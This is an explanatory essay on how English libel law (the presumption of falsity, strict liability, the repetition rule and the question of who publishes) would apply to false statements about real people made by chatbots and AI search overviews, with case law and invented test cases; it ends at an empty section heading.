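# English Defamation Rules and False Statements by Language Models about Named People

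## Libel claims and false statements by language models

Defamation law protects reputations against damaging statements. English law, the law of England and Wales, divides defamation into libel, for written words, and slander, for spoken ones. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text on request, and some of that text makes false statements about real people. Someone whose reputation suffers as a result would normally sue for libel, though a voice assistant's output could lead to a slander claim instead. A claimant (the person who sues) who wins can recover damages and may obtain an injunction against repetition.

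Two features of English libel law favour the claimant. The defendant has to prove that the statement was true, and a defendant who took every care can still lose. Judges and Parliament shaped both rules with human writers and publishers in mind, and it is an open question whether the rules suit companies that provide language models.

Web and news searches in December 2026 found no English judgment on a language model's output. News reports and blogs can miss a ruling, so a lawyer with a live case should still check the case-law databases. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) reported that no UK court had yet given judgment in a libel claim about AI-generated content. Eight months later, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) still treated the identity of the publisher as a question that English courts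 had to face "in the near future".

The nearest pending case relies on misuse of private information and data protection law rather than libel, as Stanciuc reported in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026). Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI, the company behind the Grok model, at the High Court in June 2026 over sexualised images of her that users had generated. The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability. In late 2025 Paul Tweed, a libel lawyer in Belfast, was reportedly preparing a group action against OpenAI, Google and others that would include defamation claims.

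There is no case law on this, but Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which coordinates such statements on new technology. Although the statement does not bind courts, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

### What each side has to prove

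A claimant must show that the words are defamatory, meaning that a reasonable reader would take them to say something damaging to the claimant's reputation. A false report of a prison sentence easily meets this test. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes a much weaker case involving Binns himself. A clickbait website attributed to him a quotation about robot actors that he did not recall giving and that a model had apparently generated. It also said he was a professor at Cambridge instead of Oxford. The words themselves hardly denigrate him, so a claim would have to rest on the embarrassment of appearing on such a site.

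The words must also refer to the claimant, by name or in some other way that lets readers identify the person. And the claimant must prove publication, meaning that the words were communicated to at least one person other than the claimant. Someone who asks a chatbot about themselves and is the only person to read its false answer has no claim over that answer.

A statement that only one person has read may not meet the last element. Under section 1 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, a statement is defamatory only if its publication has seriously harmed the claimant's reputation or is likely to do so. A business that trades for profit must show that the harm has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. According to the Act's official notes, "likely" covers harm that has not yet occurred when the claim begins.

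Falsity is not one of these elements. Once the claimant has proved them, the defendant needs a defence. It can prove that the statement was substantially true, or argue that the statement was honest opinion or was published on a matter of public interest. The opinion and public interest defences both depend partly on what somebody believed. Other defences protect intermediaries, such as hosts, that carry someone else's words.

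The burden of proof is the duty to establish a fact. In civil cases the standard is the balance of probabilities, which means the fact must be more than 50 per cent likely to be true. If the evidence makes an allegation 80 per cent likely to be true, or only 20 per cent, the result is the same whoever has the burden. The burden decides the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced or there is hardly any, because the party who bears it then loses on that fact.

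A recent English case shows how the burden of proof works, although it did not involve AI. A couple who ran two "free software" websites accused Matthew Garrett, a software engineer, of being responsible for a campaign of abuse and harassment through anonymous accounts. When Garrett sued for libel, he did not have to prove that somebody else was behind the accounts. The defences of truth, honest opinion and public interest all failed for lack of evidence, according to Simkins, in *"Free software" activist wins libel claim over alleged responsibility for harassment campaign* (2026). The High Court awarded Garrett £70,000.

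Strict liability means that the claimant does not have to prove fault, which is carelessness, recklessness or knowledge that a statement is false. Much of the law on accidents does depend on fault, so a driver who took reasonable care does not normally have to compensate the person the car hit. But an editor who checks a story with several sources and honestly believes it has still published a libel if the story turns out to be wrong. Binns and Edwards describe English libel as strict in this sense, while noting that some defences depend on the defendant's state of mind. Care can therefore matter to a defence, most obviously when a journalist relies on the public interest.

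The burden of proof and strict liability are separate rules, though people often conflate them when arguing about AI. The burden of proof matters when nobody can establish what happened, and strict liability matters when a defendant was careful but the statement was plainly false. Parliament could change either rule alone. For example, it could make claimants prove falsity and still hold a careful company liable, or it could keep requiring the company to prove truth but excuse it if it had taken reasonable care.

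### How a model produces a false statement about a person

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. To train the model, the developer runs it over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities, until its predictions fit that text better. Further training then favours answers that follow instructions and that people rate highly.

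In this procedure, the model draws on associations learned in training and does not look the person up in a register. These associations hold a great deal of accurate information about people whom many texts discuss. For a person whom few texts mention, the associations are thin, and the most likely next words may come from stories about other people. Suppose a user asks why a particular provincial accountant was in the news. Many news stories about accountants concern fraud, and they typically include a charge, a court and a sentence. The model can fill in plausible details for each. The resulting false report reads just like a true one, because the model produces both by the same process.

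Language models have made false statements about real people in several ways. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as one of the guilty parties in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been a whistleblower. Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered as a reporter. In both cases, genuine texts connected the man with the crime, but the output misstated his role. Another output confused Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert, with a convicted terrorist of the same name. The claim about Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, seems not to have come from any such confusion. ChatGPT produced an account of a sexual harassment accusation against him arising from a student trip to Alaska, and cited a *Washington Post* article that never existed.

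A hallucination is a false output that no source supports. Newer models still produce them. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) discuss defamatory hallucinations in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Language models usually draw each token at random from a range of candidates, so the same question can produce a damaging sentence for one user and a harmless one for the next. The claimant therefore has to establish what a particular reader saw on a particular day, whereas a claimant suing a newspaper can produce the printed page in court.

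Many products now search the web before the model answers. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model predicts its answer from both. This gives the model current information, and the answer often includes links that a reader can check. Searching also changes the kinds of errors the model makes. A model that answers from training alone can generate an allegation that nobody ever made. When it works from web pages, there is usually a source, but the source may be false, or the model may combine an accurate page about one person with a page about another.

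A language model that accurately repeats a false statement from a web page has not hallucinated, but the company that displays its answer may still be liable for libel. Binns and Edwards point out that anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author.

### Developer, operator and user

The developer is the company that trains a model. The operator offers it to the public in a product, and the user types the request, or prompt. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, but an operator can also build a product on another company's model. A newspaper's staff choose the subject, write the words and approve them before publication. With a chatbot, the user chooses the subject, the model generates the words, and usually nobody at the developer or operator sees them before the user does.

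The parties in the Asato case already dispute how much responsibility follows from each role. SpaceXSI argues in its defence that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026). Asato replies that the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add details of its own, and published the results from an account it controls. A libel claimant could make much the same points about text.

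A chatbot's answer goes to the user who asked for it, often one person who deliberately typed the claimant's name. An AI overview, the summary a search engine displays above its results, appears to people who may only have wanted a list of links, and similar wording can reach everyone who searches for the same name. Keystone Law's *Defamatory AI summaries* (2026) describes an interim injunction that a Munich court issued against Google over overviews that put a business's name beside the German word for a scam.

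It is harder to decide whether a developer is a publisher when other people download and run its model. Some developers release a model's parameters as files, which others run on their own machines and can modify. Such a developer normally sees neither the prompts nor the outputs, and it cannot recall the copies. The operator of a chatbot or an AI overview can at least try to block a false statement once it has notice, meaning a complaint that identifies the output. Under the UKJT statement, a developer does not escape liability merely because it is remote from the output. According to *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), a developer that only licensed its model might still count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

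Users can also republish a model's output, as the website that quoted Binns did. Anyone who republishes a false statement becomes a possible defendant. Binns and Edwards doubt that such a site would be worth suing, since its owners may be abroad, hard to identify and short of money, and they see the company behind the model as a more attractive target.

### Three test cases

Three fictitious cases, with their facts held fixed, make it easier to compare one legal rule with another.

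The first is the invented conviction. A user asks a chatbot about an accountant and gets the answer that she went to prison for fraud, but no such trial took place. Court records can quickly settle whether the statement is true, so it makes little difference which side has the burden of proof. The main dispute is about fault, and whether a company should still pay damages if it tested its model carefully and had no idea that this sentence would appear.

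In the example of the disputed accusation, an AI overview repeats an online claim that a man harassed a colleague, which he denies. Nobody investigated at the time, and no record can settle what happened. Neither side can prove its account, so the burden of proof decides the issue of truth. English law places that burden on the operator, which therefore loses on this issue, though the man would lose on it if he had to prove the claim false.

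Allegations that are true but cannot be proved are the hardest on the defendant. For example, a model may output a true statement that a powerful person took bribes, when the people who know about the payments will not testify. Wills, who has written on language models in English and Canadian libel law, expects courts to try a truth defence for a model's output as they do today, by summoning witnesses, taking affidavits and hearing cross-examination. Without the witnesses, the defence fails even though the statement is true.

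A judge would have trouble telling the last two cases apart, because in both someone has made a grave allegation that the evidence does not establish. The reader knows the bribes were real only because the example stipulates it, and the truth about the harassment remains unknown. A rule that protects the accurate statement about bribery by moving the burden of proof will therefore also protect the overview about harassment, even if that accusation is false. To separate the two cases, a court would have to consider something other than proof of truth, such as the quality of the sources behind each output.

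## The English presumption that a defamatory statement is false

English courts treat a defamatory statement as false unless the defendant proves that it is substantially true. A claimant begins by setting out the words and their damaging meaning. Claimants usually add that the words are untrue, but they need no evidence of this. If the defendant does not raise a defence of truth, the court assumes for the rest of the case that the statement is false.

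A trial in December 2003 shows how strong this presumption can be. The *Wall Street Journal Europe* had reported that the Saudi monetary authority was monitoring bank accounts for links to terrorism, and it named the Jameel group of companies. Mohammed Jameel and one of the companies sued. The newspaper did not try to prove a link to terrorism, because it had promised its sources anonymity and could not obtain the evidence in Saudi Arabia. The judge told the jury that the claimants were "entitled to that presumption of innocence" and that the untruth of any defamatory allegation was "an absolute fundamental assumption in this case", as quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *The Wall Street Journal Europe Sprl v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The jury awarded Jameel £30,000 and the company £10,000, but the newspaper eventually won on appeal with a defence other than truth.

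### Proving that the sting is true

Under section 2 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, the defendant must show that "the imputation conveyed by the statement complained of is substantially true". An imputation is the damaging meaning a reader would take from the words. The section replaced the case-law defence of justification. According to the Act's official notes, Parliament meant the new defence to broadly reflect the existing law, so the older judgments still guide the courts but don't bind them.

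In *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a defendant need not prove every word true, only the "sting", the part that does the damage. If a chatbot reports that a man served four years for fraud when he served three, the sting is true and the defence succeeds. If he had only paid a fine for filing his accounts late, proving the fine would not help, because it supports a much milder meaning than the words carry.

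When a statement makes several distinct allegations, the section 2 defence can succeed even if the defendant fails to prove one of them, provided that the unproven allegation does not seriously harm the claimant's reputation given the allegations that are true. This could matter for language models, which often mix accurate details with invented ones. If a chatbot correctly reported a surgeon's conviction for manslaughter but invented a parking fine in the same answer, its operator would probably still have the defence.

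The defendant must state in its written defence which meaning it will try to prove true, and list the facts it relies on. At trial, the court decides whether the evidence proves those facts and then whether the facts establish the sting. Juries used to decide these questions, but a judge now normally sits alone.

The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. Lord Justice Brooke, who gave the main judgment in *Chase*, added that the more improbable an allegation is, the stronger the evidence must be. The threshold remains just over 50 per cent, but a judge is much less likely to have taken bribes than a driver is to have been speeding, so it takes more evidence to prove the bribery.

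### Guilt, suspicion and investigation

The meaning of the words determines what the defendant has to prove. An allegation of crime may mean that the claimant is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the claimant, or only that there are grounds to investigate. Lord Devlin distinguished these three meanings in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph*, a 1964 case about newspaper reports of a police inquiry into a firm. Lawyers now call them the *Chase* levels.

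A defendant whose words allege guilt must prove guilt. If the words mean only that there are grounds to investigate, proving that an inquiry took place may be enough, according to the Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay*. The *Chase* case shows that reasonable suspicion is harder to prove than it sounds.

In June 2000, *The Sun* ran the headline "Nurse is probed over 18 deaths" above a story about terminally ill children and overdoses of painkillers. The nurse, Elaine Chase, sued. The newspaper argued that the articles meant there were reasonable grounds to suspect her, and did not try to prove that she had killed anyone. As grounds, it listed complaints by colleagues and a parent, her suspension from work, and a police investigation with 53 officers and 155 interviews. By then the police had concluded that there were no grounds to suspect her of hastening any child's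 death.

The Court of Appeal upheld a decision to strike out this part of the defence before trial. To prove reasonable suspicion, a defendant normally has to point to something the claimant did. It cannot rely on other people's suspicions of the claimant or on events after publication. Brooke observed that allowing the newspaper's list to stand would have reversed the burden of proof by making Chase disprove the accusations herself. The High Court applied the same principles in *Miller v Associated Newspapers* in 2012. According to the New Law Journal's *Libel & slander*, the ruling meant that a defendant could not offer as a primary fact that somebody "announced, suspected or believed the claimant to be guilty".

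Judges do not have to choose one of the three levels, which the High Court called "a helpful shorthand" in *Brown v Bower and Another* (2017). In *Charman v Orion* (2007), a case about the book *Bent Coppers*, the police officer who sued argued that the book meant he was guilty, and the publishers argued for something less. The judge settled on a meaning slightly above reasonable suspicion.

Small changes in a model's wording can change what its operator has to prove. If an answer says that police looked into a company's invoices, proof of the inquiry may be enough. Another user who asks the same question might read that the company's director "is suspected of fraud", and the operator would then need evidence about what the director did.

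### Repeating someone else's accusation

Under the repetition rule, a person who reports an accusation has to prove that the accusation is true, and proving that somebody made it is no defence. Lord Devlin said in *Lewis*, in a passage the Court of Appeal quoted in *Chase*, that a defendant who presents a libel as a rumour must still prove the rumour true. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* explain that section 2 preserves the rule by requiring proof of the imputation.

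This affects any product that searches the web and summarises what it finds. If an AI overview accurately quotes a forum post that calls a man a thief, the operator must prove the theft to establish a truth defence, even if the overview attributes the claim to the post and links to it. The attribution may, however, soften what readers take the words to mean.

A defendant may still use hearsay, a statement made outside court, as evidence of the underlying facts. In *Chase*, Brooke said that the Civil Evidence Act 1995 in theory allows a defendant to rely on hearsay "of whatever degree" for this purpose. The defendant must notify the other side, and the court can order the person who made the statement to come for cross-examination. The judge decides how much weight to give the statement by considering whether that person could reasonably have testified, whether the account dates from the time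 of the events, whether it passed through several people, and whether anyone had a motive to mislead. An operator could therefore offer the forum post as evidence, but an anonymous post written years after the alleged theft would carry very little weight.

### Reasons for the presumption

The presumption follows from English law's treatment of truth as a defence that the defendant has to raise. The court starts by assuming that the claimant has a good name, and a defendant who disputes this has to show why. The Court of Appeal explained in *Chase* that the defence exists because nobody should recover damages for injury to a character they do not have or do not deserve. Brooke took this and the related principles from a line of cases going back to *McPherson v Daniels* in 1829.

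The British government defended the presumption before the European Court of Human Rights in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005). It argued that a party who asserts a fact should ordinarily have to prove it. It also said that claimants would otherwise often have the unreasonable task of proving a negative, and that people who choose to publish an allegation can fairly be expected to have evidence for it.

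A committee of MPs reached a similar view in 2010. The libel barrister William Bennett reported in *Culture, Media and Sport Committee, Defamation Recommendations* (2010) that the committee thought accusers should have to prove their accusations as a matter of natural justice. It supported this only for claims by individuals. For companies, it suggested that Parliament consider reversing the burden, as 5RB's *Select Committee report published* also noted. Bennett found the distinction curious and wondered what would happen when one company sued another.

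Specific allegations are easier to disprove than vague ones. If a chatbot invents a story that someone stole from a particular shop on a particular afternoon, that person may have an alibi, but if it calls them "known for dishonesty", they have nothing definite to disprove. Claimants can also deny an allegation on oath, and a judge may well believe them if the operator has no witness. Some claimants could therefore prove falsity if the law required it.

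People who argue that accusers should have evidence assume that accusers gathered some before publishing. A newspaper normally has notes, documents and people it can call. The operator of a chatbot that answers from training alone has no file on the person, and may first hear of the allegation when the complaint arrives. An operator could say that this makes the burden unfair. A claimant could reply that a company with no evidence for an accusation should not be supplying it to the public. The claimant has the stronger argument about the burden of proof. The operator's real complaint, that it did not know what its model would write, is about fault.

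### The case against it

The main objection is that a publisher can lose a case over a true statement, as in the bribery example. A publisher that foresees this may cut the allegation or not print the story. No lawsuit follows, so nobody can count how many true statements go unpublished.

English PEN, the writers' organisation, complained that libel was the only area of English law in which "the defendant is guilty until proven innocent". The comparison is loose, because a libel defendant is not on trial for a crime and civil defendants often have to prove their defences. The judge in the Jameel trial used the same language on behalf of the claimants, whom the newspaper had associated with terrorism. In *Free Speech Is Not For Sale* (2009), English PEN and Index on Censorship, a free speech organisation, recommended requiring claimants to show both damage and falsity. Parliament moved some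 way towards the damage requirement in 2013 when it introduced the serious harm test, but it left the burden of proving truth on the defendant.

The law reform organisation JUSTICE argued in its briefing *Defamation Bill* (2010) that the burden of proving truth, together with high legal costs and the threat of substantial damages, puts enormous pressure on defendants to settle. Defendants may settle even when they could prove their statements true, because witnesses and documents cost money whether or not they would win.

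A chatbot operator has less reason to fight a defamation complaint than a blogger or a local newspaper does, though it is usually much richer. A newspaper may have spent months on an investigation and will want to defend it. One answer about one person earns an operator almost nothing, so blocking the answer after a complaint would usually be cheaper than finding out whether it is true. People could therefore use complaints to suppress accurate but unwelcome information about their past.

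### What the courts have said about free speech

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and defendants have argued several times that the English rule violates it. *Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2005, might have produced an English ruling on the question. The judges refused to hear the argument because the newspaper had not raised it at trial, as 5RB's *Jameel & Another v Wall Street Journal Europe (No.2) (CA)* reported. The decision therefore does not establish that the presumption is compatible with Article 10, although the court rejected a separate challenge to the rule that a company need not prove financial loss. (The 2013 Act has since changed that rule.)

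The Court of Appeal limited the presumption in one respect. The newspaper had also relied on *Reynolds* privilege, the forerunner of today's public interest defence, which depended on whether the journalists had behaved responsibly. The judges said the jury should not have presumed the article false when it considered the facts relevant to that defence. Responsible journalism has to be judged by what the journalists knew before publication. The error did not affect the outcome, and the newspaper lost the appeal. In 2006 the House of Lords widened the *Reynolds* defence and dismissed Jameel's claim.

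The European Court of Human Rights considered the burden of proof in *McVicar v. the United Kingdom* (2002). John McVicar, a journalist, had written an article suggesting that the sprinter Linford Christie used banned drugs. He failed to prove the allegation, and the English court ordered him to pay Christie's costs and not to repeat it. McVicar argued that Christie should have had to prove the article false. He said this would not greatly weaken the protection of reputation, because publishers would still need to check their stories.

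The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his complaint, holding that the burden was a justified restriction on his freedom of expression because the accusation was grave enough to ruin an athlete. The court also noted that McVicar's article admitted there was "no direct evidence" against Christie, and that he seemed to have become concerned with verifying the allegation to a high standard only after Christie sued. A chatbot operator that first examines an answer when somebody complains has also left verification until after publication. McVicar's argument would also be weaker coming from such an operator, because it relied on publishers checking each story in advance.

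*Steel and Morris* concerned two campaigners whom McDonald's had sued over a leaflet about its food, farming and employment practices. They had to prove the leaflet's allegations without legal aid, against a company with far greater resources. The European Court of Human Rights repeated that this burden was acceptable in principle, even when the claimant was a multinational. But it found a breach of Article 10 because the campaigners had to choose between withdrawing the leaflet and taking on the enormous, complex task of proving its allegations without proper legal help. An individual who runs a small chatbot on a downloaded model might complain of a similar imbalance, though a large AI company hardly could.

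The newspaper in the Jameel case also applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the application inadmissible in 2009 because the newspaper had won in the House of Lords and so was no longer a victim of any violation. The court acknowledged that the presumption could have a "chilling effect" on the press, but accepted it for the truth defence. It added that Article 10 does not allow a court to insist on proof of truth at trial when a newspaper has reasonably relied on a source and is excused from its ordinary duty to verify. In English law, the burden of proving truth is therefore easier to justify when a responsible publisher has another defence. It is uncertain whether an AI operator can use one, since the public interest defence depends on the defendant's belief.

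### Malicious falsehood

English law already requires claimants to prove falsity in malicious falsehood, a claim that covers false statements that cause financial loss, whether or not they are defamatory. If a chatbot falsely tells users that an accountant has retired, she may lose clients even though nobody thinks worse of her. She could not sue for libel but might have a claim for malicious falsehood.

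She would have to prove that the statement was false and that the defendant published it maliciously, which generally means knowing it was false, not caring whether it was true, or acting from a dishonest or improper motive. She would normally also have to prove financial loss, although the Defamation Act 1952 relaxes this requirement for written statements that are likely to cause such loss.

English PEN and Index on Censorship wanted to leave larger companies with only this claim. Bennett objected that media organisations very rarely act with malice, and that malice is nearly impossible to prove when they do. A company could therefore prove that an accusation was false and still lose because it couldn't prove malice, which has no bearing on whether it deserved its reputation. Most people misdescribed by a language model would fail for the same reason. The accountant can easily prove that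 she has not retired, but she would struggle to show that anyone at the company behind the model knew about the sentence before she complained.

Malicious falsehood is a poor guide to what would happen if Parliament shifted only the burden of proving falsity in libel to the claimant. A claimant in malicious falsehood must prove fault as well as falsity, and the demanding fault requirement would stop most claims about AI outputs.

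### One hundred disputed statements

A simple calculation shows who would be wronged, depending on whether the claimant or the defendant has the burden of proof. Suppose 100 damaging statements by language models each lead to a libel trial in which truth is the only issue. The evidence settles 70 of them, and the court decides those correctly whoever has the burden. The other 30 remain uncertain after both sides have called all their evidence, but 20 of these are in fact false and 10 are true.

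| The 30 uncertain statements | Operator must prove truth | Claimant must prove falsity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false statements | Claimants rightly win | Claimants wrongly lose |
| 10 true statements | Operators wrongly lose | Operators rightly win |
| Wrong results | 10 | 20 |

The English rule produces 10 wrong results, in which an operator pays for a true statement and the public may lose access to it. If claimants had to prove falsity, as they have had to in many American cases since *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), there would be 20 wrong results, each leaving a falsely accused person without a remedy.

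The English rule does better on this count if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who thinks penalising a true statement is more than twice as bad as leaving a false one without a remedy should prefer the other rule. In general, if *F* of the uncertain statements are false and *T* are true, and a mistake about a true statement is *w* times as bad as a mistake about a false one, the English rule does less harm when *F* is greater than *w* × *T*. The two rules do equal harm when *w* is 2 if 20 statements are false and 10 are true, or when *w* is one half if those numbers are reversed.

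Nobody knows what proportion of the uncertain statements are false, because a court cannot establish whether they are true. The proportion probably varies between products. An accusation that a model produces from training alone, and that appears in no source, is very likely to be false, which favours the English rule. An overview that summarises careful investigative reporting will be right more often. The weight *w* also varies. A true report that a minister took bribes matters to millions of people, while a false claim of harassment may get a private individual fired and benefit nobody.

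The count also leaves out what operators do before anyone sues. Under the English rule, operators must prove truth, so they may block accurate answers about people who complain, which would add to the 10 mistakes. If claimants had to prove falsity instead, operators might leave doubtful answers in place, adding to the harm behind the 20 mistakes under that rule. There is no obvious way to tell which effect would be larger.

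### The presumption in the three test cases

The presumption makes little difference to the accountant with the invented conviction, because court records show that she has none and an operator would probably concede that the statement was false. It would help her more against a vaguer invention, such as a claim that clients cannot trust her with money, because that would be harder to disprove.

For the man accused of harassing a colleague, the presumption decides whether the truth defence succeeds. The operator can show that somebody posted the accusation online, but under the repetition rule this does not prove the harassment. The post by itself would not give reasonable grounds to suspect him either, since it shows only that another person believed or alleged something. If the man instead had to prove the accusation false, his own testimony would count as evidence, but in this example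 it leaves the judge undecided.

The powerful person who took bribes benefits from the same rule. The operator might offer a written account by someone who knows about the payments, and the judge could consider it under the 1995 Act. But the account would probably not prove the allegation, because the allegation is grave and nobody can cross-examine the author. The *Wall Street Journal Europe* faced a similar problem of proof with its Saudi sources and escaped liability only because it had another defence.

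Strict liability matters in a different set of cases. If 50 of the 70 statements that evidence can settle are false, all 50 claimants win under strict liability. If the law required fault, and the operators took reasonable care in 40 of those cases, those 40 claimants would get no damages. Changing who must prove truth or falsity would not affect the result in any of the 50, because the evidence already shows that the statements are false.

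In most of the best-known complaints about language models, falsity is easy to prove. Brian Hood and Jeffrey Battle, for example, could readily show that the outputs about them were wrong. Binns and Edwards also mention Walters, a Georgia radio host whom ChatGPT accused of an embezzlement that never happened. Such cases may be overrepresented, since people with clear proof of their innocence have more reason to go public. Even so, a company facing such a claim would gain little from a change in the burden of proof, but a great deal from a rule that excused it if it had taken care.

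## Who counts as the publisher of a model's output

A libel claim against a company fails if the company did not publish the statement, even if the statement is false and the company was careless. An English court would therefore have to decide whether an AI operator published the model's answer before it could apply the presumption of falsity or strict liability to the operator.

In libel law, anyone who takes part in communicating the words to a reader may be a publisher. The American law professor Eugene Volokh points out in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that defamation law has always covered personal letters. A chatbot's answer can therefore count as published even though it goes to a single user.

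English courts treat authors, editors and newspaper owners as primary publishers, who are liable even if they did not know that the words were defamatory. Shops and carriers that only distribute the words escape liability, under the rule of innocent dissemination, if they neither knew nor should have known about the libel. The rule protected newspaper sellers in *Emmens v Pottle* (1885), which the Court of Appeal relied on in *Tamiz v Google Inc* (2013). The court also cited a 1932 case about Woolworth, which had sold remaindered American magazines containing a libel. Woolworth was not liable, because nothing about the magazine should have alerted it and it had not been negligent in failing to inspect samples. An AI operator would want to be treated as a distributor like Woolworth, while a claimant would argue that it is a primary publisher like the magazine's owner.

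### Four cases about other people's words

The oldest of the leading cases on intermediaries concerns a golf club in Seaford. Somebody posted a typewritten verse on the clubhouse wall after some illegal gaming machines were removed. Edmund Byrne, a member, said the verse accused him of disloyalty for informing the police. He sued the club's owners, Robert and Aletta Deane, who had not posted it. The trial judge awarded him forty shillings, according to the press report *Provocative Verse Leads to Libel Action* (Papers Past).

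In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), all three judges found evidence that at least one of the Deanes had published the verse, though Byrne lost the appeal because most of them thought it was not defamatory. The club's rules banned notices without the secretary's consent, and the secretary had read the verse and left it up. Lord Justice Greene asked whether a defendant who does not remove a libel has "really made himself responsible for its continued presence". The Deanes had no part in posting the verse, so they became responsible only once they knew about it and could have taken it down.

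In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), the internet provider Demon stored a defamatory message on its server and left it there for ten days after the claimant asked for its removal. The High Court held that Demon published the message every time a customer opened it, though it had a statutory defence until it received the complaint.

In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), John Bunt sued three people over online postings, along with AOL, Tiscali and BT, which had connected them to the internet but did not host the message boards. Mr Justice Eady held that a publisher needs "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words". The providers had been as passive as a postal service, so they were not publishers. Bunt had emailed AOL before he sued, but the emails did not make it a publisher because they only asked for a customer's name and address and did not ask it to remove anything.

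Wills doubts the authorities behind this test. The court in *Emmens* first accepted that the newspaper sellers were liable on the face of it, and then considered what might excuse them. The other old case Eady cited, *McLeod v St Aubyn*, was about contempt of court. The claimant's lawyer in *Tamiz* also attacked *Bunt*, but the Court of Appeal found no fundamental error in it.

Eady applied the same test to a search engine in *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* (2009). The claimant sold distance-learning courses in game design under the name Train2Game, and users of a web forum had called the courses a scam. A Google search for "Train2Game" returned a snippet, a short extract from the forum, containing the words "new SCAM". The company sued the forum and Google.

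Eady decided that Google had not published the snippet, because the user chose the search terms and software produced the result without any employee taking part. Being told about the words did not make Google a publisher either. Google could block particular web addresses and was doing so, but the forum could move the page, and nobody at Google knew what future users would type. Eady thought that Google could hardly have agreed to publish words it was trying to block.

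The Court of Appeal was less generous in *Tamiz*. Payam Tamiz, a former Conservative council candidate, complained about anonymous comments on London Muslim, a blog hosted on Google's Blogger platform, including claims that he dealt drugs and had stolen from his employers. Google received his letter of claim in early July 2011 but did not forward it to the blogger until 11 August. The blogger removed the comments three days later.

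At first instance, Eady compared Google to the owner of a wall that vandals had covered with graffiti. The Court of Appeal preferred to compare it to the owner of a notice board, because Google offered the space on its own terms, supplied design tools and advertisements, and could easily remove a blog. Google was not a publisher before the complaint, because it did not know about the comments and had no reason to. It arguably became one after it had been given a reasonable time to act, as the golf club's secretary had. Tamiz still lost, because so few people were likely to have read the old comments in the weeks after that that any harm was trivial. The court therefore did not finally decide whether Google was a publisher.

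### Is a chatbot's answer like a search snippet?

A chatbot's operator could rely on much of the reasoning in *Metropolitan*. Software produces the answer, the user chooses the question, and no employee reads the text before it goes out. Blocking a false claim is also imperfect, since it may return in different words. Binns and Edwards acknowledge these similarities but consider the case a questionable precedent even for search engines. In their view, early internet judgments wrongly treated algorithms as if they acted independently of the companies that program and tune them for profit.

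A snippet also differs from a chatbot's answer because its words come from someone else's web page. Google copied the word "scam" from a forum whose operator was a defendant in the same case. Eady noted that people with a genuine grievance would, at least in theory, have a remedy against whoever put the original words online. The accountant in the invented conviction case has no such person to sue, because nobody had accused her of fraud before the chatbot's answer.

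The *Metropolitan* rule can leave a claimant with nobody to sue, even over a snippet. In a later case against the BBC, the claimant said that a Google snippet gave a defamatory summary of a BBC article. According to SCL's *Internet Libel*, the judge thought it would be unjust to hold a web page's publisher responsible for a snippet that becomes defamatory by taking words out of context. Since Google was not liable under *Metropolitan*, no one would be responsible for the distortion. AI overviews create many more chances for such distortion because they combine and reword several pages at once.

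Eady compared the search engine with a library catalogue. A cataloguer who only lists a book is not responsible for its contents, but one who writes in the catalogue that the book accuses a politician of corruption could be liable for repeating the accusation. Google was not liable because nobody there had chosen the words of the snippet. Nobody chooses the words of an AI overview either, but an overview looks far more like the second kind of catalogue entry because it summarises what the sources supposedly show, often in sentences that none of them contains.

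The test in *Bunt* may also be easier for a claimant to meet than the phrase "knowing involvement" implies. Eady J required either some awareness or "an assumption of general responsibility", such as editors have for a newspaper they have not read in full. An operator's role looks more like a newspaper owner's than a telephone company's. The operator selects the model, writes its standing instructions, decides which subjects the model should refuse to discuss, and sells the answers under its own brand. It intends those answers to reach users, although it does not know what any particular answer will contain.

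These points suggest that an English court would probably treat the operator of a chatbot or an AI overview as a publisher even before it has notice of the statement. *Metropolitan* leaves some doubt, because a High Court judge would normally follow another High Court decision unless convinced that it was wrong, and the Court of Appeal distinguished *Metropolitan* in *Tamiz* without overruling it. If a judge did extend it to chatbots, the operator would have a good chance of avoiding liability for anything its model generated before a complaint, and perhaps for some time after.

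The developer of a downloaded model has a better argument that it is not a publisher. In *Bunt*, Eady looked at "what the person did, or failed to do, in the chain of communication". If a blogger downloads a model, runs it on a home computer and posts its answer about the accountant, the blogger has published the answer. The developer did not send it to anyone, could not have seen it, and cannot remove it after a complaint, so the reasoning in *Byrne v Deane* does not apply. But the developer did far more to shape the words than the maker of a printing press does, because it trained the parameters that generated them. English courts have not yet decided whether that is enough to make it a publisher.

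### The argument that nobody wrote the words

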